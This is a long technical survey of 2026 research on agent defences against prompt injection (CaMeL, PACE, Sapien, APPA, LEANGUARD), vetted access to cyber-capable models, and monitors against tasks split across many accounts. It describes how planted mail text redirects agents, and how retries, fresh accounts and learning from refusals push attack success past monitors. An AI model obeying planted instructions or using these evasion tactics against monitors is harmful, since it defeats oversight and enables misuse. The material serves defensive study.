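Suppose Ana has an agent with tools for reading mail, looking up contacts and sending mail. The system treats her contact list as trusted because she wrote it, but treats the contents of her mail as untrusted because anyone can send her a message.

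In Willison's version of the example, the agent may send mail only to an address from a trusted source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes CaMeL formally, has an example with a different rule, under which the subject and body must be trusted but the address need not be.

| Ana's request | Tool calls | Rule on recipients | Rule on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting | Look up Bob, send | Allowed | Allowed |
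| Remind Bob, whose address is in my last e-mail | Read, send | Blocked | Allowed |
| Send Bob a summary of my last e-mail | Read, look up Bob, send | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send the reply my last e-mail asks for to the address it gives | Read, send | Blocked | Blocked |

The second and fourth requests use the same tools in the same order, so a rule based only on order could not allow one and block the other, as the rule on text does.

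The rule on recipients would still let planted text reach Bob in Ana's name. The rule on text would still let an attacker redirect Ana's reminder, though the attacker would learn only about the meeting. Applying both rules closes both gaps but allows only the first of the four requests, all of which an honest user might make. Ana could have the other three carried out by approving each one individually.

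If Ana asks only for a summary, and the e-mail contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the agent can't obey it. The program for this task has no line that sends mail, and the planted instruction can't add one because the program is fixed before the agent reads the e-mail.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues as writing that CaMeL "effectively solves" this benchmark. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with their own design, also called PACE, and got less favourable results for CaMeL. Each table cell shows the success rate of the most effective type of attack, then the share of tasks completed.

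| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 16 to 27 percentage points. The attack rates of 28 and 36 percent are hard to reconcile with a design that keeps planted text away from the planner. They may partly reflect how Li and colleagues set up a rival system.

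Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In 22 cases the plan failed to do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. But CaMeL also blocked at least 17 tasks, all of them false positives. In practice the user could have approved some of these. Willison worries about relying on user approval, because people who have to approve many actions start saying yes to everything. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

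Planning before reading has a more basic drawback. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it severely restricts an agent whose next step depends on what it finds. On AgentDyn, another benchmark in the comparison by Li and colleagues, CaMeL completed between 0 and 3.75 percent of tasks, while undefended agents completed 63 to 75 percent.

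### Permitting patterns instead of fixed plans

Designs from 2026 try to recover this usefulness. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own steps within a pattern that a separate language model writes from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. If the request is "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only an amount on the list.

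The steps of some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list", aren't known at the start. In this case the pattern has a gap, which the system fills once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then give the agent orders, but the user chose to have the agent follow the list.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the patterns under the harsh assumption that an attacker completely controls the agent, and checked whether a pattern permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks, and agents using it completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without it.

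They also tested Sapien on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, and gave the attackers goals that required the same tools as the user's task. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's sequence rules excluded 64.6 percent of these attacks, about twice the 32.4 percent excluded by a plain list of permitted tools. More than a third of the attacks still fitted a permitted pattern, much as control-flow bending fits a permitted graph.

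PACE also lets the agent plan freely and intervenes just before each call. One check looks for a path by which untrusted or secret data could reach a dangerous action. The other compares the call's concrete effects with what the user's request authorised. On a subset of AgentDojo tasks, either check alone stopped every attack, but the share of completed tasks fell from 76.8 percent to 13.6 percent with the path check and to 64.6 percent with the authorisation check. The tested system therefore allows many calls that the path check would block, provided the request authorised them. Its strongest proofs cover a stricter version that doesn't make these exceptions.

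### Finer permissions

A tool call is often too large a unit to trust or distrust as a whole. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a programming agent that reads the log of a failed test. The agent can reasonably use the log to find the name of the file to repair, but not to determine whether a manager has approved the repair, even if the word "approved" appears in it.

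The design therefore checks three things separately. Each sensitive argument must have a source that is valid for that argument. The exact effect, such as the change to the file, must be authorised, and so must the decision to make the call at all. This last check prevents planted text from triggering a second payment by asking for a retry. All three permissions apply to one specific action, so an attacker can't reuse them for another.

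In 400 test runs with programming agents, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the 169 failures, 73 occurred because the system could not parse the output, 61 because the effect was not authorised, and 35 because the agents did the job badly.

The rules also took considerable work to write. For 24 kinds of action, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 arguments, 85 of them sensitive, and run 141 tests on the code that validates them. An audit of these policies found 18 problems, half of them severe.

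### Ways out of a refusal

Information-flow control has a tendency to get stuck. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, explain why with a label L = (R, t) for everything the agent has read so far, where R is the set of people who may see it and t is its level of trust. When the agent reads something new, with the label (R′, t′), the labels combine as

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

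Suppose the mail agent starts with trusted material that Ana, Bob and Carol may all see. It then reads a suspicious message that only Ana and Bob may see. The new label is ({Ana, Bob}, suspicious). Nothing the agent reads later can add Carol back or raise the level of trust, because the label records the intersection of the permitted readers and the minimum trust level across everything read so far. The agent can no longer write to Carol in this session, even about something unrelated.

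APPA offers remedies where other systems would just stop. The agent can complete a missing step, get approval for that exact call, or pass the data through an approved tool that removes the secrets. It can also read risky text in a separate branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that returns only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, so the text never enters the main conversation. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still make the branch return the wrong severity.

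They tested APPA on 20 office scenarios of their own design. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88 percent of the tasks, compared with 56.5 percent without branches and 35 percent without the remedies. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions, so the remedies accounted for most of the completed tasks without visibly weakening the protection. The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than the total of 600 runs with three models suggests, because those runs repeated the same 20 scenarios.

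### Facts lost between controls

A combination of these controls can fail even if each one works. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that a gateway approves for "merchant 9". Another program then translates that name into an account number. If that program is faulty and supplies the attacker's account, a later control may work as designed and still sign and authorise the wrong payment, because nothing checks that the account belongs to the merchant. Rust code and C code protected by control-flow integrity (CFI) can fail together in a similar way.

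The proposed remedy is a signed record that stays with the action from the original permission to the final effect. A program that changes an important detail must attach evidence for the change, in this case a statement from a trusted directory that links the merchant to the account.

Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks based on 32 kinds of fault. The best incomplete combination of controls allowed harm in 65.6 percent of the attacks, while the full system allowed none. The full system also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. Zheng and Yang chose the faults to test the system's own requirements, so the results show that it works as designed but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

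### What the rules can guarantee

Qu and colleagues divide the security of an agent into four properties and ask how far existing methods can enforce each.

| Property | Requirement | What existing methods can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action stems from the user's instructions | Strong guarantees, at a cost in usefulness |
| Data flow integrity | Data reaches only permitted destinations | Strong guarantees, if someone writes a policy for each tool |
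| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description says | Partial protection, by inspecting and isolating tools |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't sway the agent's decisions | No guarantee |

They credit CaMeL with full enforcement of the first two properties and none of the others. For the fourth, let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a request q after reading material d, and let δ be an addition that shouldn't affect the right answer. Judgement integrity requires

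J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the addition.

Suppose Ana asks the mail agent to read three quotes from builders and tell Bob which is best. One builder's quote includes a paragraph of invented praise, and the agent recommends that builder. It used the right tools in the right order, and the message went to the right person. Even a perfect record of where the data came from wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent was supposed to base its decision on the quotes.

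Judgement is harder to protect than the other properties because a system can keep outside text away from the choice of tools, but not from a decision that depends on the text. Sapien's patterns can include a narrow question for another language model, such as whether a summary is faithful to the original. Planted text may fool that model too, so Tiffany and colleagues use it only to add restrictions to a pattern.

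### When the user is the attacker

All these designs treat the user's request as the source of authority. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not judge whether a request is harmful, and they leave scams to the model's training and to content filters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request among three main gaps in CaMeL and proposes filters for requests and answers. Those filters are again single-request safeguards, which are weak against decomposition.

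If Ana is a fraudster who writes a false invoice and asks the agent to send it to everyone in the contact list, the agent sends it. Both rules allow this because the addresses come from the contacts and the text comes from the user. The espionage group that used Claude Code could have passed the same kind of check, because its own program issued the instructions for each task. PACE's authorisation check, the less burdensome of its two, would have blocked little.

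### Rules that apply to every user

An operator can also write rules that no user may override. Nikolaou and colleagues express such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One form is

AG(a ⇒ AG ¬b),

which means that on every possible path, once step a has happened, step b must never follow. If a is "read the payroll" and b is "send mail outside the company", the rule forbids that combination for everyone. A session that sends the mail first and reads the payroll afterwards is still acceptable.

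The CaMeLoT system translates an agent's plan into a map of possible steps and checks every path before any tool runs. Its developers tested it on an agent that handles security alerts, with rules such as "confirm which computer is affected before isolating it". CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans they had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, they had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL can't easily express them.

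In a further test, more relevant to malicious users, the user told the agent to skip the required approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, although the plan did what the user had asked.

Other systems apply such rules while the agent works. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies them as the model generates each tool call, so that it produces only permitted calls. APPA can require that a certain event has not happened before a call. Once the event has happened, nothing the agent does can satisfy the rule, and only an authority that can waive it can let the call through.

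Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, provide the best evidence of what operator rules cost. Their system has three types of rule. A permit makes an action available, a requirement adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid rules the action out. It allows a call if and only if

- at least one permit covers it,
- every requirement that applies is met,
- no forbid applies, and
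- the system can evaluate all of these without an error.

Conditions can refer to the past, for instance by requiring that the agent has looked up a flight before cancelling it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the checking program matches the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules themselves are right.

They tested the system with five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. They turned the companies' written policies into 45 rules for 43 tools. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, such as an order, without the rules and none with them. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the system only refused a call, and to 70.9 percent when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The second drop was not statistically significant.

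In a different benchmark, DTap, the success rate of direct attacks, which normally come in the user's own request, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent when agents could read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. That share stayed the same for the telephone company, because none of its harmless tasks required the agent to change anything.

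The contrast suggests that how much a rule burdens honest users depends mainly on whether they need the steps it forbids. An airline loses little by forbidding refunds on non-refundable tickets, since its honest customers aren't entitled to them. But the payroll rule would block an accountant who sends the figures to an outside tax adviser every month, just as it would block a thief. The accountant's task is a matched benign request for the whole combination.

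Small errors in writing the rules also make the system stop more calls than it should. In the customer service tests, it stopped 411 calls because an earlier step was missing or out of order. Of these, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the companies' policies.

Such rules are harder to write for general-purpose agents. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Forbidding it for everyone prevents legitimate refunds, but letting everyone use it makes theft possible. An airline knows what its agent is for, while the provider of a general assistant knows only that it should do what users ask. The provider could still forbid a few combinations that honest users almost never need.

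The rules also work only on steps the system records. APPA shares its history among the branches of one job, and LEANGUARD can group events by customer, but neither can count a step the attacker takes elsewhere.

When honest and malicious users need the same steps, setting a condition on combining them can hinder honest users less than a ban. For example, an operator could require proof that a network's owner has agreed before an agent scans the network and then tests passwords, rather than forbid the combination. LEANGUARD accepts such facts only from trusted records, so a user who merely claims to have permission, as the espionage group did, would not satisfy the rule. An honest tester would satisfy it only if someone had already verified the permission and entered it in those records.

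## The case for controlling who gets access

Requests alone may not show whether a security tester has permission, so another option is to find out who is asking. A provider can let everyone use a model for most purposes but reserve its most dangerous abilities for people and organisations it has checked. Researchers have proved that a provider needs some extra signal of this kind when attackers spread their requests across unconnected accounts.

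Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards at the time that were strong and precise enough to release a model like Claude Mythos to everyone. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations, such as those that maintain critical software.

### How vetting helps the public filter

Suppose, as before, that a service receives 200 matched benign requests and 80 pieces of harmful tasks, four to a task. Its filter can't tell the two apart and blocks a tenth of each, which stops 8 pieces and refuses 20 benign requests. Now suppose the people behind 150 of the benign requests get approval and move to a separate service. The public filter can then block half of all such requests while refusing only 25 benign ones, 5 more than before, and it stops 40 pieces. If it blocks at random and attackers don't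 retry, an attacker's chance of getting all four pieces falls from about 66 percent (0.9⁴) to about 6 percent (0.5⁴).

The real gain would be smaller, because attackers do retry and a stricter filter also catches more unrelated traffic. The gain also depends on keeping attackers out of the separate service.

### What each check costs an attacker

An identity check limits how many separate histories one person can have. The six people who attacked the monitor that compares accounts used 1,159 user names. If each name had required a passport, they would have had about six names, and a monitor that kept one record per person would have had far more of each attack in a single record. The check doesn't help with the three friends in the museum, because they are three different people.

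A simple formula shows how identity checks, account costs and suspensions work together. Suppose a task has k pieces, and a monitor recognises the task once one account has asked for m of them. The attacker can then safely request only m − 1 pieces from each account. If an account costs c, and the provider suspends a share s of the attacker's accounts before they yield anything, the expected cost is

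c × ⌈k / (m − 1)⌉ / (1 − s),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With six pieces, m = 3 and half of the accounts suspended, the attacker needs six accounts on average. That comes to $6 if an account costs a dollar, but $3,000 if each one requires another person's identity at $500. An honest user pays once and keeps the account.

Suspension works better with identity checks for the same reason. If accounts are unverified, a suspended user can return with a new e-mail address, but if a passport is required, they may not have a second one to register with. But this also makes a wrongful suspension much worse for an honest user.

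Payment and rate limits do less against decomposition. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so six answers of a thousand tokens each cost 24 cents in total, plus a little for the questions. The tasks in the studies need only a few requests, which any reasonable daily limit would allow. Rate limits matter more when an attack needs many requests. At 100 requests a day, leaking a page one bit at a time would take 160 days, and the 198,000 attempts that produced one serious jailbreak of the Anthropic classifier system that uses the least compute would take a single user more than five years.

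### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's current models are the clearest example of tiered access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Flagged requests usually go to an older model, now Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An attacker who splits up a task still gets Fable's full ability on every piece that the safeguards don't flag.

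Security professionals apply for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds the development of attack tools and authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

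An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A monitor can't detect this approval from the conversation. But Anthropic asks for the confirmation when the team applies, so it relies mainly on the team's word for later tests. It still forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

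OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing and exploit development. Google's version is for organisations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Lowest tier only | Blue tier only | No individual route listed |
| Checks | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; registration number for organisations; proof of experience for Red Team Access | Identity check, paid plan and hardware security key for individuals; stronger checks for Red | Background checks on security history and ethical record |
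| What approval adds | Mythos, and fewer blocks on other models | Fewer refusals on some models; specialised cyber models for Red only | Gemini models for cyber defence |
| Use for customers | Needs separate approval | Only through a partner programme | No sharing or resale of access |

Companies also use these schemes to decide who gets a new model first. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners in September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because it feared the model could make cyberattacks much worse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

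The number of impostors who get through is unknown. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's description of its scheme gives figures on fraudulent applications or shared accounts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned stronger barriers against unauthorised users. Individuals who already had access had until 1 October to add a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in.

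Vetting doesn't remove the need for good filters, because the public version of a model is safe only if its filters keep it from doing what the restricted version does. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for its next generation of models, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers improve. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the company, disclosed the pause and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause keeps new abilities from both attackers and honest users, but both can still use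 the models already on sale, including Fable 5.2.

### Giving out results without giving out the model

A provider can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. One example is what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which employees of an approved firm handle a customer's security work with Claude's help. They check the results themselves and pass on only the final product, so the customer never sees the model's raw output. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that access stays with the approved partner, and that safeguards can include logs, human oversight and agreed limits on what to test.

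Software can enforce part of this. Anthropic also offers Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users get only certain kinds of output, such as a flaw or a patch, and the model rejects requests to carry out an attack. A stricter design would run the whole job in a sandbox, a closed environment on the provider's computers, and release only the repaired program.

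All of this makes pooling harder, because an attacker can combine only the answers that leave the service. In the museum, the staff could plan each visitor's morning and hand over a timetable instead of lists of rooms. A player would learn where to go at nine, but not which twelve rooms face north. With enough timetables, the player could still reconstruct the lists. Even one result can be dangerous if it describes a flaw that nobody has fixed, so the provider also needs to know that the customer owns the code. Some honest users need the outputs that such a service withholds, for example to test a security product against real attack methods, and they have to apply for direct access.

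### Independent researchers and poorer countries

The schemes tend to favour established organisations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing. Anthropic's lowest tier does include its strongest model, Mythos 5.2, so a researcher who works alone can get it for defensive work. The company aims to decide on applications for that tier within two days. OpenAI is more restrictive, and lets individuals apply only for Blue, which doesn't reduce refusals on its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

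Researchers in poorer countries may find it even harder to get access. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down: Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is, or may worry about the laws where it operates or the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. An honest firm can't change its government, and if its country has no public business register, it may struggle to supply evidence that Anthropic can check independently. Paid plans, hardware keys and professional certificates also cost more relative to income in poorer countries. Anthropic's description of the programme doesn't break down approvals by country, so the size of the effect is unclear.

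OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access. Organisations without approval can also hire an approved security firm. These options help those who need protection more than they help researchers who want to investigate flaws themselves.

### Privacy and borrowed identities

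Vetted users give up more privacy than others. They hand over identity documents. By default, Anthropic keeps their data and has people review what its automatic checks flag. Google requires organisations to track their employees' use. A penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't yet fixed, which gives attackers a reason to steal the stored records.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, with automatic monitoring there, but this isn't yet generally available. Identity checks could also reduce the need to examine unrelated users' conversations together, because a provider that knows which accounts belong to the same person can compare that person's requests. This works only against attackers who act alone.

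Better technology can reduce the problem of stolen credentials. The criminals who stole a company's AI access key used it for about three weeks. Keys for Defense Access now expire within seven days, so those criminals would have had to steal a new one at least twice. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting such keys and will require a sign-in method that resists phishing, the theft of login details through fake messages or websites.

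None of this stops an approved user from sharing access deliberately. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and requires background checks and company-controlled devices, which makes sharing riskier. But an impostor could try to join an organisation as a trusted member, as the people who sought remote jobs under false identities did. A well-funded intelligence service could also recruit someone inside an approved firm. Vetting is therefore likely to stop many more amateurs than state attackers, such as the group that used Claude Code for espionage.

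### Open models and the argument for resilience

No provider can check who uses an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. An attacker can use such a model for the parts of a task that a closed model refuses, so restrictions on closed models give less protection as open models improve.

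Supporters of restricted access reply that it gives defenders time to prepare. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to Fortune (2026), which also quotes Anthropic's warning of "an upcoming wave of models" that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the restricted release as a window in which to fix flaws before similar models become widely available. The window was short, since Anthropic released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

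The case for resilience is that such windows are short. If attackers will eventually get the same abilities anyway, defenders should put more of their effort into making attacks do less damage, for instance by repairing software faster. OpenAI similarly tells its partners that a report of a flaw protects nobody until someone has put a fix in place. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws, software makers fix 50 a week, and attackers get a similar model after 12 weeks, when 400 flaws are still open. Delaying the attackers by another four weeks would leave 200 open, but fixing 100 a week without that delay would close all 1,000 two weeks before the attackers get their model.

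Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. SecurityWeek reports that the grants will pay for patches, for repair processes that other projects can reuse, and for approaches that resist whole classes of attack. Memory-safe programming languages are one such approach. These measures work against any attacker, because a repaired flaw is useless both to an impostor with approved access and to someone with an open model.

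Resilience can't yet replace access control, though. Old software takes years to replace, and many organisations are slow to install even the fixes they have. The case for checking who gets access is stronger in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines within days, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop, make and distribute.

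## Whether a provider can know which answers will be combined

An identity check can show a provider which accounts belong to the same person, which the requests alone may not reveal. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if an attacker uses several accounts that the provider can't link, even a monitor that interprets every request correctly can't stop decomposition without also refusing many honest users. Yet other researchers have built monitors that catch attacks spread over unlinked accounts, with false-positive rates that look tolerable. Which result applies better to a real service depends mostly on how similar its honest and malicious requests are.

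### Two mornings with the same log

Suppose the museum's chatbot receives the three questions, about north-facing rooms, clocks and opening times, one each from three phones that have never contacted it before. The phones might belong to the three friends, who will pool the answers and find the prize, or to a painter who wants steady light, a clockmaker and an early riser, who will never meet. The museum's log is the same in both cases, so a rule that relies only on the log must make the same decisions in both. It either lets the friends find the prize or refuses at least one of the strangers.

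The general proof works the same way. Sun and colleagues compare two worlds that differ only in who receives the answers. Everything the provider can see is the same in both, including the wording, order and timing of the requests and the accounts they come from. The provider therefore makes the same decision on the first request. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is too, and this continues through the last request. If the provider's rule involves chance, the proof uses the same random draws in both worlds.

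Better analysis of the requests doesn't help. A monitor may compute suspicion scores, summaries or embeddings, or examine the model's draft answers and activations, but all of these derive from the requests, so they come out the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues even give their ideal defender unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which piece each request supplies. The proof doesn't cover information from other sources, such as an identity document, a network owner's permission or a trusted record of what somebody later did with the answers.

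This part of the argument shows only that a monitor can't be certain, which may not matter much in practice. If strangers hardly ever asked those three questions on the same morning, the museum could always refuse the third and rarely be wrong. To show that protection requires refusing many honest requests, Sun and colleagues must also assume something about how common and how similar those requests are.

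### The cost of stopping one attempt

They assume that nothing the provider can see distinguishes the attacker's request for a piece from the matched benign requests for it. Given what the provider knows, each of these requests is equally likely to be the attacker's.

Suppose that on a normal day 60 honest visitors ask the museum about opening times, 30 about north-facing rooms and 10 about clocks. A player asks each question once. The chatbot now has eleven questions about clocks and can't tell which is the player's. If it refuses that one with probability p, it also refuses each of the ten honest ones with probability p, which makes an average of 10p wrongful refusals. Withholding either of the other two answers would mean more wrongful refusals, so complete protection requires ten a day. If the museum accepts only one a day on average, the best it can do is draw lots each morning and refuse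 all clock questions on one day in ten, which lets the player succeed on the other nine.

The same reasoning extends to any number of tasks, provided that no two share a piece. Let B be the number of matched benign requests that the provider expects to block. Let D be the number it must block to disrupt every task, which it finds by taking the least requested piece of each task and adding up the honest requests for those pieces. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can guarantee is

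max(0, 1 − B/D).

In the museum, D is 10 and B is 1, so the rate is 90 percent.

To achieve this with many tasks, the provider has to draw one lot for all of them. If it drew a separate lot for each task, every task would be just as well protected on average, but an attacker who would accept any of them could usually find one that was unprotected that day.

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5 percent of the benign requests. That share is lower if tasks have pieces in common, because one refusal can then disrupt several tasks. When Sun and colleagues merged pieces until 80 percent were shared, the share of benign requests refused fell to 13.4 percent.

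### Honest users the provider recognises

The 17.5 percent figure applies when honest users, like attackers, always arrive through accounts the provider has never seen. Suppose all the honest questions about clocks come from the account of a clock collectors' club. The museum can then refuse the first question about clocks from any new account and answer the later ones. This stops a player who asks only once, while the club is refused only on its first visit.

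If honest users behave like this for every piece, complete protection requires one wrongful refusal per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (about 0.8 percent). The requests are the same as before, so the difference between 0.8 and 17.5 percent comes entirely from how honest users are grouped into accounts.

The real situation is probably in between. Sun and colleagues drew 800 random groupings and allowed the monitor to block 1 percent of matched benign requests. The median attack success rate was 80 percent, and for nine-tenths of the groupings the rate was between 36 and 91 percent.

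### What retries change

A refused attacker can try again. Let R be the number of attempts allowed for each piece, including the first, and let b be the share of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, counting honest users' retries as requests too. Let d be the share it would have to block to disrupt every task if nobody retried. The lowest attack success rate becomes

max(0, 1 − b / (d(R − (R − 1)b))).

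The formula follows from counting refusals. Suppose the provider activates its defence with probability x and then refuses every request for the pieces it has chosen to withhold. A share dx of honest users receive R refusals each, and the rest send one request each and get an answer. Honest users therefore send an average of 1 + (R − 1)dx requests each, of which Rdx are refused. Setting b equal to the fraction of requests refused and solving for x gives the share of attacks that the provider stops.

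For the median grouping, d = 0.0506. With b = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80 percent. With two attempts the probability is 1 − 0.01/(0.0506 × 1.99), or about 90 percent, and with sixteen it is about 99 percent. The table compares these rates with those for the two extreme groupings, again with 1 percent of matched benign requests blocked.

| How honest users arrive | d | One attempt | Two attempts | Sixteen attempts |
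|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through one familiar account for each piece | 0.008 | 0% | 37% | 92% |
| Median of the random groupings | 0.0506 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Always through new accounts | 0.175 | 94% | 97% | 99.6% |

The rise depends partly on how one counts the harm to honest users. Since b includes every refusal, an honest user who is refused sixteen times counts sixteen times. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts such a user once. If f is the share of honest users who never get their answer, the lowest attack success rate is 1 − f/d, whatever the number of attempts. With f at 1 percent and the median grouping, it stays at 80 percent, but one of every 100 honest users is refused sixteen times, so 16 of the 115 requests from those 100 users fail. Retries are therefore less of a problem than the table suggests for a provider that cares mainly about how many people it turns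 away.

This reassurance holds only if the monitor blocks every version of a withheld piece. Real monitors are less consistent, so retries work better against them. In the earlier example of a filter that blocks half of all requests for the pieces, an attacker had a 6 percent chance of getting all four. With five independent attempts at each piece, the chance is 88 percent, because each piece gets through with probability 1 − 0.5⁵.

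Attackers can also learn from refusals. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, a program whose only feedback was whether its own requests got through reached an attack success rate of 99.4 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for a fixed strategy. The provider gains no comparable advantage, because it can't tell from a refusal whether it has stopped an attacker or an honest user.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

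To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues invented 500 programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran everything in an isolated environment. They set nine aside for development. Of the other 491, 262 passed all the tests for decomposition, including that the assembled program worked. The main collection contains the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched benign requests. Language models wrote these requests, and the researchers kept one only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request.

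They compared ten policies, including no defence, under their usual limits on wrongful refusals (1 percent for matched benign requests, 0.5 percent for the rest). They set the thresholds on one group of tasks and tested them on others, some similar to the first group and some of new kinds. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate with one attempt, then the share of matched benign requests refused.

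| Policy | Similar tasks | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Filter that reads only the current request | 100% / 0% | 99.0% / 0.3% |
| Clustering across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% / 0.6% | 2.5% / 64.7% |
| Language model with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% / 1.4% | 48.6% / 19.0% |
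| Exact knowledge of every piece, with one record for all users | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 25.5% |

No policy stopped attackers who could retry while staying within the limits. The policies that stopped many attacks refused far too many honest users, and several others blocked nothing because no useful threshold met the limits.

The last row is the most informative, because that policy made no mistakes about what a request was for. It refused a request only if the answer would complete a harmful set, yet it still refused more than a fifth of the honest requests. Waiting for the last piece also leads to more refusals than necessary. On the similar tasks, a defender who knew all the requests in advance and withheld the least requested piece of each task would have refused about 17 percent. When the policy kept a separate record for each account instead, it refused no honest requests, but attackers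 who used new accounts always succeeded. A policy with information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests.

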